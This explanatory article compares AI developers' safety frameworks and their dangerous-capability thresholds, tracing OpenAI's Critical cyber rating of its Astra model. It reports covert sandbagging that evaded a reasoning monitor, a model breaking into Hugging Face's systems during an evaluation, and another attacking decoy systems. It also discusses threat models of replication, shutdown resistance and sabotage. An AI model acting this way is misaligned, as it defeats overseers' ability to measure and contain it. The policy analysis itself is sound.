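# Why AI developers and governments test for the same few dangerous capabilities, and what they leave out

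## What is a dangerous-capability category, and what changes when a risk is on the list?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test new models for a few dangerous abilities before releasing them, and some governments run their own tests. Testers group these abilities into dangerous-capability categories, or risk categories, such as cybersecurity or biological and chemical weapons. A category covers what a model could do, or help someone do, if nobody stopped it. Developers use other methods to test whether a model behaves well in everyday use.

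A developer sets out its categories in a framework, a published document that states which severe risks it watches for, how it measures them and what it does when a model crosses a limit. OpenAI first issued its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and published the second version in 2025. No law required companies to write the early frameworks. *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' assessment of two of them, supported the practice but found the documents underspecified and not conservative enough, and argued that one-sided commitments by private companies cannot replace public policy. Some jurisdictions have since passed laws. OpenAI now keeps a separate compliance document for the rules of California and the European Union, though it still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of how it handles the most serious risks.

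Governments test models through institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the company's flagship model in September 2026, describes one institute's contribution. Before the release, UK AISI tested whether Astra had abilities that could help it escape monitoring. One test measured how well it solved maths problems without written reasoning, which matters because developers monitor models partly by reading their reasoning. The institute put Astra's time horizon (roughly, the length of problem it gets right half the time) at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI said that testing time had been short, that it had not finished testing Astra as an agent, and that it made no claim about how well the model could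 be monitored overall. OpenAI itself rated the model and decided to release it.

### Two kinds of test

In an ordinary safety test, evaluators prompt the model for harmful instructions, abusive content and the like, then check whether it refuses, offers something safe instead or complies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Refusing a harmful request counts as a pass. OpenAI runs a version of this test on difficult conversations drawn from real use and reports the share of responses that stay within its policies.

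Designers of a capability evaluation want to know what a model could do for a determined adversary who had already got past its refusals, so they try to get the strongest performance they can. OpenAI commits to testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the highest settings and the best available supporting software, and to treating the result as a lower bound on the model's capability. If the model still refuses, OpenAI counts the refusal as a correct answer.

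Counting refusals as successes can decide the result. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory skills that people learn only by doing the work. OpenAI set the threshold at 80%, the experts' consensus score. Astra scored 63.33% when refusals earned no credit, but 90.00%, above the threshold, when OpenAI counted them as successes.

A model might deliberately underperform on capability evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment tested what Astra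 can do when told to, so it isn't evidence that the model held back in the tests behind its ratings, but it does make a reassuring score harder to rely on.

### What listing a risk sets in motion

OpenAI's list covers only risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A risk must also meet five criteria, one of which is that the capability can be measured. Risks that qualify become tracked categories, which OpenAI measures at every covered release.

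For each category, OpenAI staff first write a threat model describing who could cause the harm, how, and which obstacle a capable model would remove. In biology, the High threat model concerns a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI measures uplift, which is how much more that person can do with the model than with the tools available in 2021. If the baseline were whatever tools are on the market today, each new generation of public models would make the next one look harmless.

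Developers use the threat model to set a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases an existing danger, while one at Critical creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. The cybersecurity thresholds are roughly as follows (a zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about).

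| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI commits to |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Tighter security around the model; safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use |
| Critical | Without a person's help, build working zero-day exploits of all severities in many hardened critical systems; or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

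OpenAI first runs what it calls scalable evaluations, which are automated tests with pass marks. Staff set each mark in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. OpenAI supposes that a novice's main obstacle is hands-on laboratory skill, so the four biology tests for High all concern troubleshooting and tacit knowledge. One test consists of 322 virology questions, on which 36 human experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set the mark at 31%, about the level of the 80th-percentile expert, and Astra scored 55.78%. Astra passed three of the four tests, though OpenAI suspects that two of those three have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI rated the model High in biology as a precaution, so the rating was a judgement informed by the marks. Where the automated results leave doubt, OpenAI can order a deep dive, such as a laboratory study with human participants or an assessment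 by outside specialists.

The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff appointed by the company's leadership for one-year terms. The group can decide that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a deep dive. If it decides the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report describing the ways the harm could happen, the measures against each, how well those measures performed in testing and how much risk remains.

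A safeguard is any measure that makes a capability less likely to lead to harm. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers five current defences against people who misuse a model: filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the finished model further, monitoring, controlling who gets access, and evaluating the model before release. OpenAI also plans for misaligned models, which cause harm by their own actions against their developers' intentions, with measures such as restricted permissions and automated oversight of what the model does.

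After reading both reports, the Safety Advisory Group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards, but it has no veto. OpenAI's chief executive, or a person he designates, makes the final decision and may act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the full board can reverse it. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

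### Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On the night of 6 August, after internal tests and expert assessments of the unreleased Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and increased testing of its safeguards. It took these steps before formally rating the model, as its framework calls for work on safeguards to start once a model appears likely to cross a threshold.

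Over the following weeks the testers gathered evidence, which OpenAI published on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, staff built a new version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections, so that opening a web file was enough to let it run commands on the computer. It also chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first time it had given a model that rating. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but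 the expert assessments in the post covered one browser and one operating system, so the rating took some judgement, and OpenAI chose the one that lost it time and sales.

OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September despite the rating. Its most advanced cybersecurity functions were open at first only to a small group of testers, and later to people doing defensive work through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also placed decoy targets in an impossible or very hard hacking exercise to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. A week after the release, OpenAI added to its system card that the absence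 of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. In November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, only to selected security customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

The list caused less of this than the sequence suggests, because OpenAI was also responding to a security incident. In July an unreleased OpenAI model (not Astra) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI attributes its two-week pause in some frontier training to that incident. The universal monitoring of Astra and the limits on its cyber functions follow more directly from the threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at roughly 20%. Safeguards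 that depend on an estimate of capability fail when the estimate is too low. Constantin also reported that, according to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nobody had been monitoring the model that broke out because the company had underestimated what it could do.

The case also tested the framework's strictest rule. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical standard, promised to halt development until it had specified one, and expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026 it halted part of the work and continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. A defender can reply that the rule applies to a model that has reached Critical and that new requirements were in place by then. But the 1 September post lists measures for Astra and gives no general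 Critical standard like the framework's standard for High. By 18 August OpenAI had said it was rewriting the framework. It did not mention the Safety Advisory Group in any of its three public posts on the decision, the last of which was *Safety overview* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell what the group recommended.

### What an unlisted risk gets instead

OpenAI has an intermediate tier, called research categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The company promises to develop threat models and tests for these capabilities and, in some cases, specifies a further response. For instance, if it finds that a model can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests, it is to use a conservative estimate of the model's true ability.

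A company handles risks outside both tiers under its general rules. Persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or actions, is the clearest example. When OpenAI took it off the list in 2025, it pointed to its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, its investigations of influence operations, and the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. These measures have some effect, but a usage ban stops only people who obey it or get caught, and investigators usually find an influence operation after it has begun. The Model Spec is also partly aspirational. When OpenAI revised it in October 2026, the company said its current models did not yet fully reflect it, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

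Many other harms get ordinary safety tests. The Astra system card reports results on self-harm, violence and, for users under 18, emotional reliance on the model, mostly as comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. A bad result on these tests might well delay a launch, but the Preparedness Framework sets no consequence for one. OpenAI's newer requirements for evidence before training continues, outlined in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, deal with containing models and investigating misaligned behaviour, so they would do little about a harm that arises when people use a model that follows instructions as intended.

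Nobody at the company has a duty to look for a risk that no policy names and no test covers. If the August 2026 tests had shown a leap in Astra's ability to change people's minds rather than its ability to break into software, no threshold in the Preparedness Framework would have triggered a rating, a pause or restricted access.

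## Which risks do the developers' frameworks list?

The developers' lists of risks overlap heavily, and the table below shows where they differ. For example, a large improvement in a model's ability to persuade people would not have triggered any threshold at OpenAI, but it might have at Google, which has a provisional threshold for harmful manipulation, the dangerous form of persuasion.

The rows for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google come from the companies' own documents: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025; Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July; and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, published on 17 April. The rows for Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models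 can do. METR finished it in December 2025, so any of those four companies may have changed its list since. The last row is for Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, which applied its own framework to existing models in a technical report of July 2025.

"Threshold" means the developer has described a level of ability or behaviour at which it promises to take further action. "Under study" means it is researching the risk but has not set a threshold. "Named" means it lists the risk without a threshold. Loss of control here includes misaligned models, deception and autonomous replication.

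| Developer | Biological and chemical weapons | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Cyberattacks | AI R&D automation | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Threshold | Under study | Threshold | Threshold | Under study | Absent |
| Anthropic | Threshold | Absent | Absent | Threshold | Threshold | Absent |
| Google | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold (exploratory) |
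| Meta | Threshold | Absent | Threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| xAI | Threshold | Named | Named | Absent | Threshold | Absent |
| Microsoft | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Absent | Absent |
| Amazon | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Absent | Absent |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Threshold | Absent | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |

All eight developers set a threshold for biological or chemical weapons. Six set one for cyberattacks and six for AI R&D automation, though not the same six. Four set one for loss of control, three for nuclear and radiological weapons, and two for manipulation.

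### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The OpenAI row describes the 2025 document because the rewrite that the company announced in August 2026 does not appear to have come out by mid-November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes a safety process with protections arranged by stage of development, from research in sealed-off computing environments to public release, and a required safety review before a model moves to the next stage. This process strengthens the checks on models still in training but doesn't settle which dangers the reviewers should look for. OpenAI was still using the Critical rating that month, for GPT-6 Cyber.

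Both of OpenAI's "under study" entries come from its five research categories, which are long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and adaptation, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. The "absent" entry for manipulation refers only to the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's 2026 legal-compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has headings for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

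Anthropic's list has changed more than OpenAI's. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, the company set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for AI R&D automation, and said it was still investigating cyberattacks. Version 3.4 has four thresholds, none of them for cyberattacks or for nuclear or radiological weapons. The first covers known chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers novel ones. The third covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, such as models that a laboratory relies on to build their successors. The fourth covers automated research in fields where fast progress could upset the balance of power, including energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, although for now Anthropic evaluates only AI research.

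The missing cyber threshold in Anthropic's main policy is the biggest surprise in the table, because a cyber rating slowed OpenAI down in August 2026. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that stronger safeguards for cyber abilities might turn out to be unnecessary, for example because defenders could use the same abilities. Anthropic gives no specific reason for the change in the policy's changelog. It does say that it wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it handles other concerns through its usage rules and legal requirements through separate documents. The missing threshold is not evidence that Anthropic has stopped testing for cyberattacks.

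Anthropic also commits to less under its thresholds than it once did. It now separates the measures it will take whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot promise to follow alone. When a model nears or crosses a threshold, Anthropic's main obligation is to publish an argument, which it does every three to six months. The August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a chain of eight claims about misalignment, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that expected harm from known misalignment is low. The report lists as a limitation that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes.

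Google's row in the table is the fullest. The April 2026 version of its framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added protections, for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. Google describes the manipulation level as exploratory and research into severe harm from manipulation as nascent, and warns that it may change the level substantially. The new version also has lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe. One of these covers stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to work out where it is running and evade basic oversight. The previous version gave nearly the same definition, but only as an illustration. A model that reaches the level now gets periodic risk assessments.

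Between late 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic and Google gave the risk from misaligned models a firmer place on their lists. OpenAI still listed the corresponding abilities as under study, even though one of its models had broken out of a test in July.

### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

Amazon has the simplest list of the four, with a threshold each for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and AI R&D automation. Microsoft lists the same risks but puts automated research under a broader heading, advanced autonomy, which begins with a model that can do several days of general work unaided. Meta lists only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It considers AI R&D automation when it tests for those two, on the grounds that the ability could make a model better at either, but does not treat it as a danger in its own right.

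xAI is the odd one out because its thresholds measure how a model behaves when someone asks it a question. To be fit for release, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they know when put under pressure. For cyberattacks xAI had set no threshold by late 2025. It relied on its models' general refusal training, and justified this by pointing to outside assessments that put them below a human professional. That argument expires when the models improve, and xAI promised to reassess it with later releases.

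### Counting the overlap

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and has compared them since August 2024. For the December 2025 edition, it checked twelve policies for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development, and quoted the relevant passages without scoring the companies. It found that the threats the policies covered most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI R&D. It also found that some companies evaluate autonomous replication, persuasion and deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own.

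METR's set included the seven companies in the table above and five others: Magic, a start-up that builds coding models; Naver, a South Korean internet company; G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi; Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses; and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The middle column below is based on METR's summary of each company's threats. The last column counts only the companies whose quoted text includes a threshold for the risk.

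| Risk | Frameworks that list it (of 12) | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | 9 |
| Cyberattacks | 10 | 7 |
| AI R&D automation | 6 | 6 |
| Nuclear or radiological weapons | 6 | 4 |
| Loss of control | 4 | 3 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 1 |

Ten of the twelve companies listed both biological weapons and cyberattacks, and six of those ten also listed AI R&D automation. Only OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Magic, Microsoft and Amazon had thresholds for all three. The companies agreed less on whether to include loss of control, which takes up much of the public argument about AI.

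These counts depend on some debatable choices. METR counted cyberattacks for Anthropic, which was still only investigating them, but left out OpenAI's research categories. The count for cyberattacks falls to nine if risks under study are excluded, while nuclear and radiological weapons rise to seven and loss of control to five if they are all included. Cohere lists malware, which could add one to cyberattacks. These changes could alter the order of the top two rows, but manipulation and loss of control would still be far below them.

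With Anthropic's new policy, nine of the twelve companies now list cyberattacks and five list loss of control, assuming no other company has changed its document.

Companies also differ in what they commit to do about the dangers they list. METR found that nine of the frameworks set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds.

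### The twelve frameworks, scored

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, graded the same twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A researcher scored each framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary treatment), giving more credit for firm promises than for phrases like "may consider". Two more researchers then checked the scores for consistency.

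The overall marks were low, with Anthropic highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8% and a median of 18%. The team deliberately graded the frameworks against the practices of older high-risk industries, so a low mark doesn't by itself show that a company is careless. They read only the frameworks, so companies got no credit for good unpublished practices and lost no marks for breaking their promises. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that reports a model's test results, despite promising to share such results. The team disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third, and this is a reason to treat that ranking with care.

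Nine of the twelve frameworks covered two to four risk domains. OpenAI scored highest for risk coverage, at 63%, and Google DeepMind came second with 43%, even though it was the only company to cover all four domains that Stelling and colleagues had suggested (cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and automated machine-learning research). OpenAI gained marks for splitting autonomy into separate parts, such as sandbagging and autonomous replication. The team calls these parts tracked subcategories, but OpenAI itself classes them as research categories, so its score rests partly on risks without a threshold. Google DeepMind clearly has thresholds for more kinds of danger than OpenAI.

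METR's summary shows a similar pattern, with five headings for Google DeepMind and three for OpenAI. By METR's headings, eleven companies have two to four, not nine. The counts differ at least partly because some headings are broader than others. xAI's two headings, malicious use and loss of control, cover several dangers that Amazon would list separately.

Company rankings vary even more with what the assessors read. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%. They note that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies' safety practices, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% but Meta only 5%. Other assessors counted safety research and model cards as well as written commitments, and Meta's framework is more explicit than much of its other safety material. These differences don't affect the finding about coverage. METR and the SaferAI team both reached that finding, but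 they read the same documents, so their agreement shouldn't count as two independent confirmations.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that twelve companies published or updated a framework during 2025. It synthesizes other people's research and does not grade the frameworks, so it is better evidence of how common they have become than of agreement about their contents.

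In identifying risks, companies scored lowest on looking beyond those already listed. Every company scored between 0% and 10% on having a process to find new kinds of risk. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining what they had excluded. Google promises to review its framework at least once a year and to keep assessing whether other domains belong in it. It draws on internal risk taxonomies and outside research for this, but it doesn't explain how it would find a danger missing from both.

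### The companies that chose differently

Cohere's and NVIDIA's frameworks differ most from the common list. Both cover harms that arise in particular uses of a model, as well as catastrophes. Cohere's framework covers malicious uses, including malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as insecure code or text that leads to illegal discrimination. NVIDIA's lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, and persuasion and manipulation. The risks that apply to a given NVIDIA model depend on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy.

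These additions show that a company can choose its list to suit its business. For example, a bank that uses a model to screen loan applicants has more reason to worry about discrimination than about virology. The additions widen the range of harms but don't make the frameworks stricter, since neither company sets a capability threshold. Companies that leave child sexual exploitation or discrimination off their lists don't necessarily ignore them, because they can handle them through usage policies and ordinary safety tests.

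Cohere also explicitly rejects two kinds of risk that others list: radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI systems that act autonomously or replicate themselves. It argues that studies of how likely these are to cause real harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", and often lack a clear account of how the harm would happen. The complaint is partly fair, and OpenAI also thinks some of its research categories need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously. But OpenAI kept studying those categories, while Cohere left its two out, and weak evidence that a danger is likely doesn't show that it is unlikely. Cohere sells business software, so its choice is easier to defend than it would be for a company training the most capable models in the world.

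Many developers have no published list of risks to compare. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit to publish a framework but had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither made the promise nor published a framework. The set of twelve therefore contains no Chinese company, and the agreement within it is only among companies that volunteered.

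The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, lists seven risk areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled autonomous AI R&D, strategic deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion, in which AI agents work together to cause harm. It sets yellow lines for these risks as early warnings, and red lines beyond which development or release should stop. The first four areas match Google's list fairly closely, except that Google also includes nuclear and radiological weapons. The other three all concern loss of control, and none of the twelve company frameworks that METR compared has a heading for collusion.

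The laboratory then tested models available in mid-2025. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or autonomous AI R&D, though newer models have probably made these findings out of date. In biology and chemistry, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were past the yellow line. It found that most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation because they were effective at influencing people. Crossing a yellow line calls for stronger protections and controlled release, so this finding was far from a prediction of catastrophe. It was the clearest warning in the Shanghai results, but of the seven companies in the table, only Google has a threshold for this ability.

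## Do the shared names cover the same dangers?

Developers that use the same name for a capability don't necessarily have the same danger in mind. Their thresholds can differ on who might do the harm, what a model would have to do for those people, what they could have done without it, and how much damage counts. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their thresholds in enough detail to compare them.

OpenAI and Anthropic define serious harm differently. OpenAI sets its minimum in figures, such as hundreds of billions of dollars lost. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". A cyberattack that cost $300 billion would meet OpenAI's definition but might not meet Anthropic's. Anthropic's threshold looks higher, but the company gives no figures, so it is unclear how much higher.

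### Biological and chemical weapons

Each company has two thresholds under this heading. Anthropic's names for them are "non-novel" and "novel" weapons production.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
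| Anthropic, non-novel | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining, and then deploying, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | No date given |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat | No date given |
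| Anthropic, novel | A well-resourced team | Designing and deploying a new weapon without one of the few specialists it would otherwise have to recruit | The best AI models of 2023 |

OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's non-novel threshold describe nearly the same person, but they differ in what that person must be able to do with the model's help. A model meets OpenAI's threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating the agent. Anthropic also asks whether the person could deploy it and whether the weapon could do catastrophic damage. A model that helped a student make a known agent but not use it could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Anthropic's.

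This difference has had little practical effect so far, because both companies already have protections against this danger. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology, and Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. The ASL-3 protections include automated filters on what users ask and what the model answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and tighter security.

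OpenAI puts biology and chemistry in one category but tests chemistry less. It gives priority to biological evaluations, because biological threats can be more severe, and uses the results as indicators for the whole category. This is reasonable if a model's skills in the two sciences rise together, as they probably do. But OpenAI would be slow to notice a model that was ordinary at biology and exceptional at chemistry.

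The companies disagree more about novel weapons. Anthropic asks whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. It has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The weapon must also be able to cause harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI asks whether a model can enable an expert to develop something new. So a model that gave a leading specialist a missing step, but could not replace them, might reach OpenAI's Critical level without reaching Anthropic's threshold.

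A model can also reach OpenAI's Critical level through automation, if it can use connected laboratory equipment to produce a regulated biological agent, even a known one, from start to finish without human help. Anthropic has no equivalent for known agents. It would have to ask whether the same system significantly helped people with basic training. The system very likely would, and Anthropic would then apply its protections for non-novel weapons.

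Google's heading is broader than either company's, because it puts biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

### Cyberattacks

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds and Anthropic has none. Comparing them is still useful, because OpenAI's cyber heading covers two different dangers and Anthropic deals with one of them elsewhere.

The more familiar danger is a person using a model to attack others. OpenAI is concerned that, at the High level, automation would remove the bottlenecks that now limit malicious hacking and tip the balance from defence to attack. The other danger is a model attacking the company that built it. OpenAI warns that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to act alone for long periods might get past sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring, which could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. Cybersecurity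 is therefore the only tracked category where OpenAI's requirements for High include safeguards against misaligned behaviour. Biology requires tighter security and protection against misuse. AI self-improvement, OpenAI's name for AI R&D automation, requires only tighter security.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems would cover part of the second danger. It applies to models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for acting on their own and for subterfuge. It could cover a model that hacked its way through Anthropic's internal systems, but it would not cover a criminal gang using a model to shut down a power grid.

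Anthropic does come back to outside attackers in its recommendations for the whole industry. It thinks a developer that has automated AI research should have to show that no user, including one backed by a powerful state, becomes significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm of any kind, which would include a catastrophic cyberattack. But those recommendations are not commitments, and Anthropic's own plan at that threshold contains no specific test for hacking ability.

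### How autonomy split into separate risks

In April 2025, OpenAI split its model autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement became a tracked category, while long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became research categories. OpenAI said that self-improvement posed a distinct danger, a rapid and hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities that might be impossible to undo. It also said that self-improvement needed different tests. It considered the threat models for the other two too immature for tracking but said those categories might qualify later.

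OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to cause a High-level harm such as a cyberattack. This makes it more a way for other dangers to arise without a person behind them than a separate danger. Consistent with this reading, OpenAI proposes that when a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, staff should also report on safeguards against misalignment.

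Its definition of replication is narrower than the name suggests. The model must be able to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit illegal acts that together cause severe harm, all "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". A model that spread by breaking into servers would not count, because it would be using cyber skills. A model could still count if it spread by other means, such as earning money, renting computers and deceiving people. The condition prevents double counting but makes it harder for replication to qualify for tracking on its own.

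Anthropic had demoted replication six months before OpenAI did, and for a different reason. Its first policy, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required, and promised a pause if the safeguards were not ready in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes. The ability to replicate was one trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned that trigger into a "checkpoint", which called only for further evaluation and faster preparation. It explained that it had chosen the original trigger partly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed replication at the level it had first considered did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. Version 3.4 of the policy has no threshold for replication.

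Anthropic thought replication was not dangerous enough at the level it had set, and OpenAI thought the danger was not well enough understood. Both are reasons to revise a threshold, but Anthropic's suggests looking for a higher level at which replication would be dangerous, while OpenAI's suggests developing better threat models, which it promised to do.

When Anthropic downgraded replication in 2024, it also added a threshold for AI R&D, reasoning that models able to speed up AI development could outpace its ability to evaluate new risks. In March 2025 it split this threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the upper if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress.

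Anthropic's lower level and OpenAI's High level for self-improvement addressed different problems, though they looked alike. Anthropic explained in a May 2025 changelog entry that its main concern at the lower level was AI systems carrying out sabotage inside the company, a danger that generally did not depend on anyone stealing the model. It therefore required an argument that it had identified and dealt with the most immediate risks from misaligned goals. OpenAI treated its High level as a sign that acceleration might be starting and that its investments in safety and security needed to be well under way, and it required tighter security at that level.

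On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) recorded in its website's change log that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower level, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later it released a rewritten policy, the current version of which includes a separate threshold for misalignment. This threshold depends on how much people rely on a model and what it can access, as well as on its abilities, so a model might meet it without being able to replace a junior researcher. OpenAI has no such threshold and treats misaligned behaviour as something its safeguards must handle once a model is dangerous for another reason.

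### Nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its research categories in the same April 2025 revision. It acknowledged that basic information about weapon design is public, but argued that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is extensive and classified. There are also physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI concluded that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

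These arguments support different conclusions. If the main obstacle is getting fissile material, a model adds little and the risk is low. If the main obstacle is secrecy, an AI company can't tell on its own how much a model adds, so it should test the model with officials who have clearance. OpenAI seems to have relied at least partly on the secrecy argument, since it kept the subject under study and promised to consult US national security officials. It also still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons, and it checks that they do with ordinary safety tests rather than capability evaluations.

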